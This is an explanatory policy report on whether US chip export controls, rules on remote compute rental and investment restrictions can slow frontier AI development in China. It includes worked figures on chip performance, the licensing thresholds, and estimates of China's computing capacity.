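# Can export controls and investment restrictions slow frontier AI development in China?

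## What would it mean to slow Chinese AI, and why does hardware matter?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run AI, and of the machines that make those chips. Since 2025, it has also restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies. One purpose of both restrictions is to slow China's development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Whether they can do so depends on what these models require and on what counts as slowing their development.

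### What a frontier model needs

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that computers adjust by processing enormous amounts of text, code and images. Building one takes chips, electricity, data, engineers and money. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026 on computing power, usually called compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or its rival Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Developers both collect and generate text for training, and some train their models on the answers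 of a stronger model, which is called distillation.

Washington has more influence over China's supply of chips than over the other inputs to AI. It has little over China's data or engineers and none over its electricity supply. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that can influence those three firms can affect how much compute Chinese companies get.

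Hardware matters most if chips are the binding constraint, meaning that more of any other input would not increase output. *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. But DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and other Chinese developers may well be short of both money and chips.

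### Training, inference and experiments

Training builds a model and inference runs the finished model for users. The same chips can do both jobs, but the jobs strain different parts of the chip. During training a chip processes many passages of text at once and uses each number it fetches from memory many times over, so the speed of its arithmetic usually sets the pace. (Thousands of chips work on one model together, so the speed of the links between them matters as well.)

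*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes two phases of inference. The chip first processes the whole prompt in a single pass, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, fetching the model's parameters from memory again for each token.

A rough calculation shows how much longer chips spend reading memory than doing arithmetic when a model writes an answer. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, takes up 140 gigabytes. Two of Nvidia's H100 chips can hold it and together read about 6.7 terabytes a second from memory, so fetching all the parameters once takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, at roughly two operations per parameter, would take less than a tenth of a millisecond. With a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than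 99% of the time. Operators avoid much of this idle time by answering many users at once, so that one fetch serves all of them. But each conversation also needs its own running record in memory, which for this model takes up another 43 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. For writing answers, fast and plentiful memory usually matters more than fast arithmetic, so a rule that limits only arithmetic will hurt training more than it hurts serving users.

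More compute allows a developer to do larger training runs, with more parameters and more data, and a decade of experience suggests that larger runs produce better models. It also allows more experiments, which take most of the budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final runs that produced released models made up 9.6% of spending on compute for research and development at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on smaller trial runs, synthetic data, and unreleased models.

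The error bars on these shares are wide, and a single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training figure. Still, the pattern complicates the simple view of chip shortages. A company with too few chips can often still do one big training run, but it has to cut the trial and error that shows which big run is worth doing. Denain and Wu point out, however, that a company that can see what worked for the leaders may need less trial and error.

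AI developers use the same chips to serve users and to build new models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between R&D and inference. If a product suddenly becomes popular, a developer with a fixed stock of chips has to either limit service to customers or put less compute into its next model.

### What an AI chip is made of

An AI chip does its calculations on a logic die, a piece of silicon about the size of a postage stamp. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, makes the die. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by different manufacturers, sit around the die and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. The H100 has one logic die and five HBM stacks, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Its successor, the H200, has the same die and six stacks of a newer kind, so it calculates no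 faster but runs finished models better. The Ascend 910C from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, instead combines two identical logic dies and eight memory stacks in one package, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

China needs both components, and a shortage of either one limits how many chips it can finish. HBM is scarce even for buyers who face no restrictions. Patel and Singh cite an analysis by the International Energy Agency, which says the shortage began in 2025 and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

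A logic die's potential performance depends heavily on the process node, the generation of chipmaking technology that the foundry uses. Nodes are named in nanometres, and a smaller number means that more transistors fit into the same area and each uses less power. The number is now only a label; the finest wires on a "5-nanometre" chip are about 30 nanometres apart. TSMC makes the H100 on a 4-nanometre process, while China's leading foundry, SMIC, makes AI chips on a process roughly equal to TSMC's 7-nanometre one. The gap comes largely from lithography, the step that prints circuits with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, but ASML cannot sell them to China, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints fine patterns in several passes. Mature nodes, usually 28 nanometres and larger, are used in cars and household appliances and are of little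 use for frontier AI.

Because chips differ so much, counting them says little. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) instead. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is to divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Take the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay within the export limits of the time. It performs 296 trillion such operations a second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion:

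296 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.15 H100e

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, equal to only 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H100, but the chip reaches that speed only if it can skip half the numbers in a calculation. Dividing by this figure makes every other chip look half as good as it is, so the conversion should use the H100's speed without skipping, which is half as high. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists this lower figure for the H200, which has the same die.

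| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100e | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500–1,600 | 0.76–0.81 | about 3.2 |

The last column shows what the unit leaves out. The H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 but has faster memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably the better chip for inference. The conversions for Chinese chips are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* rates the Siyuan 590, from the Beijing designer Cambricon, at 0.26 H100e, but another published specification would give about 0.35. All of these figures are based on specifications and don't account for breakdowns or bad software.

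US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The H20's TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368.

### Two groups of companies

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are large internet companies that also build AI models. Alibaba makes money from online shopping and cloud computing, ByteDance from advertising on TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, and Tencent from games and the messaging app WeChat. They can pay for chips with profits from these businesses. All three also have computing projects in Southeast Asia.

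DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun are mainly AI developers. Most have no other business to fund them, so they depend on investors, a parent company (in DeepSeek's case, a hedge fund) or revenue from their models. Their budgets are small by American standards. In the twelve-month periods that Denain and Wu examined, MiniMax spent $141 million on compute for research and development and Z.ai spent $216 million, while OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024. MiniMax rents all of this compute from cloud companies, and Z.ai rents most of it. Both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

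A chip ban can hurt both large companies like Tencent and startups. A ban on American investment should have little effect on Tencent, but could in principle matter a good deal to a startup that pays its cloud bills with investors' money.

### From a rule to a slower model

The case for the restrictions is that reducing a company's access to chips or money leaves it with less compute than it would otherwise have had, which delays its models or makes them weaker.

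Chip controls can fail to slow Chinese AI in several ways. A company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips may smuggle them, buy Huawei's, or rent chips in a data centre abroad (remote access). If it still ends up with less compute, it may find methods that need less, or distil a stronger model. National chip totals can also mislead. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have stood unused, many of them in badly run state-owned facilities. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the total is the wrong measure because China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up.

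Investment restrictions can fail to reduce a Chinese AI company's compute at more points than chip controls can. When an American fund has to stay away, a Chinese investor, the stock market or a government guidance fund (a state fund that invests in companies to serve industrial policy) may replace the money. Even if nobody does, the company has less compute only if money was what limited it. If it could not have bought more chips at any price, it will have less to spend on engineers or marketing, but the same amount of compute. If it can rent as many chips abroad as it can pay for, any lost investment reduces the compute it can rent. The effect of the investment rules therefore depends partly on how tight the chip rules are, and evidence that one set of rules works is not evidence that the other does.

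### Four meanings of "slow"

People who disagree about whether the restrictions work often have different outcomes in mind. The restrictions could make Chinese models trail American ones by a longer time, or make Chinese companies release new models less often, serve fewer users, or pay more for the same result. A company short of chips can partly choose which of these it faces, and avoiding one may worsen another.

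In every case, China's progress should be compared with what it would have been without the rules, which nobody can observe. Comparing the years before and after the rules is a poor substitute. According to AI Frontiers, without American pressure on the Netherlands, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. If that is right, SMIC's output could grow every year and still be far below what it would have been without that pressure.

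The same problem affects the lag, the time between an American model reaching some level of ability and a Chinese model matching it. A constant lag may mean that the rules did nothing, or that they stopped China from catching up. The lag may also grow without any new rule if US companies double their spending on data centres.

Release dates are hard to interpret. A developer can release a new version every few weeks by adding a little training to an old base model, and a long gap between releases may reflect a shortage of chips or a more ambitious project. The dates are useful only with a measure of how much each model improved on the last and an estimate of when the company would have released it with more chips.

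Limits on serving users are more visible. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it restricted outside developers' access, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. AI Frontiers concluded that July that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in model quality but might have made it harder to deploy models at scale, so the answer depends on which kind of slowing is meant. Even the effect on deployment is uncertain, since a sudden rush of users can overwhelm a company that can buy any chip. Measuring it would require knowing how many more chips DeepSeek would have had without the controls.

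Higher cost is the mildest form of slowing, and a buyer with enough money can absorb it without a visible delay. IFP estimated in December 2025 that Chinese laboratories with access to the H200 could build training clusters as powerful as the top American ones for about 50% more money, and expected the Chinese state to cover part of the difference. The models might then arrive on time despite the extra expense. American rules also don't explain every rise in cost. The memory shortage raises prices for buyers everywhere, and in 2025 Chinese regulators blocked imports of the H20 to promote domestic chips.

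## What do the US export rules on chips and computing forbid?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US export rules on chips. Most of these rules require a licence rather than ban exports outright. BIS lists the products that need a licence for a given destination and decides how to treat applications. For most of the time since 2022, it has reviewed applications to send top AI chips to China under a "presumption of denial", which in practice means refusal. Under the foreign direct product rule, an AI chip made abroad also needs a US licence if the factory used American technology to make it, as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does.

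### Chips designed to fit the limits

In October 2022, BIS restricted chipmaking machines and began requiring licences for chips that reached two limits at once. One limit was on arithmetic speed, equivalent to 4,800 TPP. The other was on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It was set at 600 gigabytes per second, the speed of Nvidia's A100, which was the standard AI chip of the time. Nvidia could therefore avoid the licence requirement by lowering only one of the two speeds. It soon sold China the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and then the H800, an H100 with the same change. Both calculated as fast as the originals. The slower links somewhat hindered large training runs but mattered much less for other work.

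A year later, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency dropped the link-speed limit and judged chips by their arithmetic alone. The formula for TPP is:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, the basic step of AI arithmetic, so it counts as two operations. The H100 performs about 989.5 trillion of them a second on 8-bit numbers:

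2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works on shorter numbers. The H100 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, so its score is the same for both.

Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have bought many small chips, each under the TPP limit, and wired them together. Chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 needed a licence if their density was 1.6 or more, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed one if their density was 3.2 or more.

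Nvidia then designed the H20, which falls just short of both combinations. It has a TPP of 2,368 on a die of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. The rule did not limit memory speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 the fast memory that makes it good at inference.

The October 2023 rule also required a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. At the same time, BIS added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to its Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence for American technology. Foundries now need a licence to make chips for them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

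BIS did not add controls on high-bandwidth memory itself until December 2024. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence too, but it reversed course in July. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican who heads a House panel on China, objected. He argued that Washington should compare an exported chip with the best chip China can make in quantity, not with the best American one. By that standard, the H20 was far too good to export, especially because of its memory. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that Trump said in August that Nvidia and its American competitor AMD had agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from high-end chip sales to China in exchange for export approvals. Chinese regulators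 then blocked imports of the H20.

BIS had meanwhile tried to control where advanced chips went outside China. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) lists two rules from January 2025. One covered how exporters should check their customers. The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and controlled the parameters of some AI models. A customer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House estimated at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and nothing replaced it for eighteen months.

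### H200 licences and Beijing's import block

In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, which is more than three times the 2023 limit and nearly seven times the H20's. Selling it to China still requires a licence, but BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) now allows case-by-case review of applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

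The conditions, as written, are demanding. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the manufacturer ships to American customers, and exports may not delay American orders. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, or a sample from each batch, before they go to China.

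The testing requirement means that chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they arrive. (The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain the detour.)

The more lenient policy applies only to users inside China. If Alibaba wants H200s for its own site in Malaysia, the presumption of denial still applies.

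| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Effectively barred since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Legal without a licence until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Effectively barred since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Legal without a licence until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Licence needed since April 2025 |
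| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 1,800 | Effectively barred |

The Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published these figures in November 2026, and Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists some of the recipients: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of firms allegedly backed by China's military. The approvals covered H200s and AMD's somewhat faster MI325X, so together the chips amount to at least 879,000 H100e. They can do about four times as much arithmetic as the 1.5 million H20s that China had bought earlier.

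Few H200s seem to have reached Chinese data centres. None had arrived by May, and in July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. By then the obstacle was largely Beijing, which restricted H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. A Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* found that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

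Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with the figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter to 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, but an H200 costs roughly $30,000. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 80,000 chips, which fits much better with several companies getting 10,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded the sale of most of the chips in Hong Kong, or there were fewer of them than Reuters' sources said.

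On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China and gave no reason. The American licences are therefore a poor measure of how much compute China gained from the policy change. They also make the export controls harder to judge later, because for much of 2026 Chinese companies were short of chips that the US government was willing to let them buy.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

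A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent it. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, gives two examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 B200s. In May 2026, Tan described such rentals as perfectly legal.

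The Commerce Department released a rule against large rentals in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule covers "super intelligence" chips. "Super intelligence" has been the US government's official term for artificial intelligence since September 2026 and does not refer to anything beyond human ability. BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is an odd thing for an agency to volunteer. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

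The rule works through the sale of chips. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to Chinese companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. In H100s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold if they are newer. An article in the National Law Review (2026) calculates that 334 B200s are enough, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Tencent's 15,000 B200s come to 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold, and INF Tech's chips, if rated like the B200, come to about seven times the threshold. The threshold is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import each year without a licence. A company can do useful research on 750 H100s,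 but it cannot train a frontier model on them in any reasonable time.

An operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing one Chinese customer's chips among several buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single system, even if the link is only digital. It is less clear what happens if a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and links them itself. In a training run, the chips would have to exchange data constantly, so the sites would probably count as linked, and the run would be slow. Chips hardly need to communicate to answer users' questions, so renting from several operators seems a more promising way around the rule for inference than for training.

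Law firms also give different descriptions of whose access counts toward the threshold. WilmerHale refers to the access that all covered companies receive at a site, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the amount provided to a single company. If the total covers all Chinese customers, a data centre could reach the threshold by renting a little computing power to each of a dozen small start-ups.

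A company counts as Chinese under this rule if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance is covered. The rule also covers companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and the other countries under an American arms embargo. The data centre must also check whether anyone in any of these countries directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer. BIS added this requirement to stop companies from escaping the rule by reorganising or spinning off a unit. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train or supply models for a covered company.

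BIS relies on chip sellers to make data centres carry out these checks. A seller must find out how the data centre screens its customers and be able to show BIS that information. If the data centre refuses or can't provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The seller must also warn buyers that they will need a licence if they later start serving Chinese customers above the threshold. BIS treats such a change of use as a transfer within the country, so a data centre can fall under the rule without buying or moving any chips.

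Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Many of the contracts in Southeast Asia run for five to seven years, according to Tan, so the decisions BIS makes this winter will affect capacity that Chinese companies had reserved into the 2030s. BIS will consider applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial a Chinese company would face if it tried to buy the same chips for its own foreign site. How strict the rule is in practice will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

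The rules exempt commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products in an online shop or chooses the next video on TikTok. The definition excludes any system that generates new content. The exemption applies only if the data centre provides the Chinese company with computing power for no other purpose, and the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. This covers a large part of ByteDance's ordinary business, but the company could not also train a language model on the same cluster, even at different times of day.

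The rule also now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on to China. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month on the products and quantities shipped. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without this licence, but it cannot rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, because the rule on rentals makes no exception for American operators.

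The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company to design its own AI chip and have a foreign foundry make it. BIS already presumed that any chip made with an advanced process was a restricted AI chip, and it has now removed some of the ways a foundry could prove that a Chinese designer's chip was not.

None of this applies to data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. Chinese companies seem to have avoided this until now, probably because American agencies can more easily watch what they do there.

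According to the Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, China's Ministry of Commerce objected on 17 November that the rule interfered in normal trade and promised unspecified countermeasures. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia expected no loss, because it has more orders for its newest chips than it can fill. The rule could remove roughly as much demand from Chinese renters as Jefferies forecast without reducing Nvidia's revenue, since other buyers would take the chips.

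### Can the Commerce Department regulate a rented service?

For many years BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that export law covers goods, software and technology, and that a company renting out computing power sends its customer none of these, only the results of calculations.

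BIS also acted as if it needed a new law when it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the export-control statute to cloud services. The House has passed versions of the bill twice, but it has not become law. WilmerHale points out that BIS has now claimed a power that Congress was still considering granting, and doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule.

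BIS defends the rule as a regulation of chips. The main licence requirement applies when a supplier exports a chip knowing how the buyer will use it, and BIS has long controlled exports according to their use. Even Tan, who wrote before the rule existed and considered the rentals legal, thought BIS could restrict foreign data centres by attaching conditions to the licences for their chips, although it had never done so.

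BIS also maintains that some of these rentals were already illegal. The October 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent abroad "for" a company with its headquarters in China. BIS now reads this as covering any data centre where such a company is the exclusive or main remote user, with more than 50% of the total compute, and suggests that companies in violation report themselves. The National Law Review article sharply criticises this reading because the 2023 rule did not mention rented computing and the data-centre industry in Southeast Asia had grown on the assumption that renting was allowed. Under this reading, an operator that built a site mainly for one Chinese customer in 2024 may have been breaking American law for two years.

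The rule's legal basis is probably strongest for new chip sales and weakest for the 90-day requirement. A foreign operator that already owns its chips and keeps serving the same customer has not exported or changed anything, and WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the new licence would lift. But few operators will want to challenge the requirement in court. Those without a licence risk restrictions on their future purchases, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and a data centre that cannot buy Nvidia's next generation of chips will soon lose customers. Nvidia has said that it will implement the rule, and it supports legislation that would formally authorise the rule.

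### Location tracking and the bills in Congress

A licence requirement does little if BIS cannot find out where chips go after delivery. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, favours "ping-based" verification backed by physical inspections. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond means that the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away. A slower reply does not necessarily mean that the chip is farther away, because an indirect cable route or a busy network can also cause the delay.

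CSET estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell neighboring warehouses apart. CSET expects such a system to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs at a feasible price, but thinks policymakers have paid too little attention to the system's shortcomings.

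Location tracking also can't detect when a Chinese company rents chips remotely. A chip it rents in an approved data centre in Thailand is where it is supposed to be, so only the customer checks can reveal who is using it.

The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking chips is feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could of course do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to install its own tracking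 software, Fleet Intelligence. The software covers just over 100,000 chips so far, a small fraction of those in use, and Nvidia has not given a date for the requirement.

The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsored, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that every advanced chip sent abroad have some mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would accept a ping-based system or periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could have time to prepare. The complaint seems fair, although the department could choose stricter methods when it writes the rules.

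By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, turning what is now a licensing policy into law. The Match Act concerns chipmaking machines. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but these three measures could still be dropped from it. Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from the previous year's bill at a late stage.

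The AI Overwatch Act also contains provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, which might settle part of the dispute over BIS's authority. The Remote Access Security Act would go further by redefining exports to include remote access, which would let BIS also regulate rentals from data centres inside the United States.

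## How much computing power do Chinese AI companies have, and where does it come from?

ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies had access to compute equal to about 2.8 million H100s early that year. The analysts were confident in this figure only to within an order of magnitude. Nvidia's accounts give a fair idea of its legal sales to China, but there are no comparable records of smuggled chips, and the four big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

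### Four sources of compute

ChinaTalk estimated each source separately and added up the results:

| Source | Estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
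| Total | 2,842,000 | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range for the total that runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. Adding the figures this way gives a 90% range only if all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the range should be narrower.

Legal imports are the best-known part of Chinese AI companies' computing power. Measured in H100e, nearly half of these imports are H20s and a quarter are H800s, not counting H200s and gaming cards. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI in 2026 because the cards fall just under the export limits. A card just below 4,800 TPP counts as 0.3 of an H100, so a million of them could add up to 300,000 H100e.

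Huawei chips provide more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, sold 470,000 chips, but they are so slow that they add the equivalent of only 70,500 Nvidia H100s. ChinaTalk's estimates of how many chips these companies sold are reasonably reliable, but its estimates of each chip's performance are less so.

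Rented compute is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's estimate. ChinaTalk estimated the size of known projects, such as a cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, then applied a multiplier to account for unreported rentals.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between about 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower figure is the total of the rentals that journalists and researchers have documented. The upper figure is the most that Chinese companies could in principle be renting. King calculated it by taking all the AI chips sold worldwide since 2022 and subtracting sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out computing power, and the capacity reserved for American AI developers. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower one, if the reports are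 accurate.

Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In April, ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and foreign sites. This seems mistaken, because during training the chips have to exchange data quickly with one another, but not with computers in China. Moving the training data abroad is inconvenient, but a company has to do it only once. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months.

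Epoch AI estimates that the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. China's 2.8 million would be 14% of that, or 9% without the chips it rents from foreign companies. American cloud companies held about 16 million H100e, according to King. The world total has grown a lot since then. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

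### Estimating compute from what it is used for

A second ChinaTalk analyst, who had not seen the first result, estimated how much compute China's AI services and training runs would need. Inference came to 237,000 H100e working around the clock. The largest part of this was businesses using AI models in their own software, at about 50,000 H100e. Some 300 million casual users, who each ask a few short questions a day, needed only about 1,000. The analyst assumed that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time:

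237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e

For training, the analyst began with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and raised the figure by half, on the assumption that Chinese developers understate their use of chips. Extending this to about twenty developers, and adding video and other models, gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip that trains for four months of the year at 80% utilisation supplies 2,336 hours:

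298,000,000 ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e

Together, inference and training need about 558,000 H100e. The last step was to assume that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, because the rest are in transit, in reserve, being installed or between training runs:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

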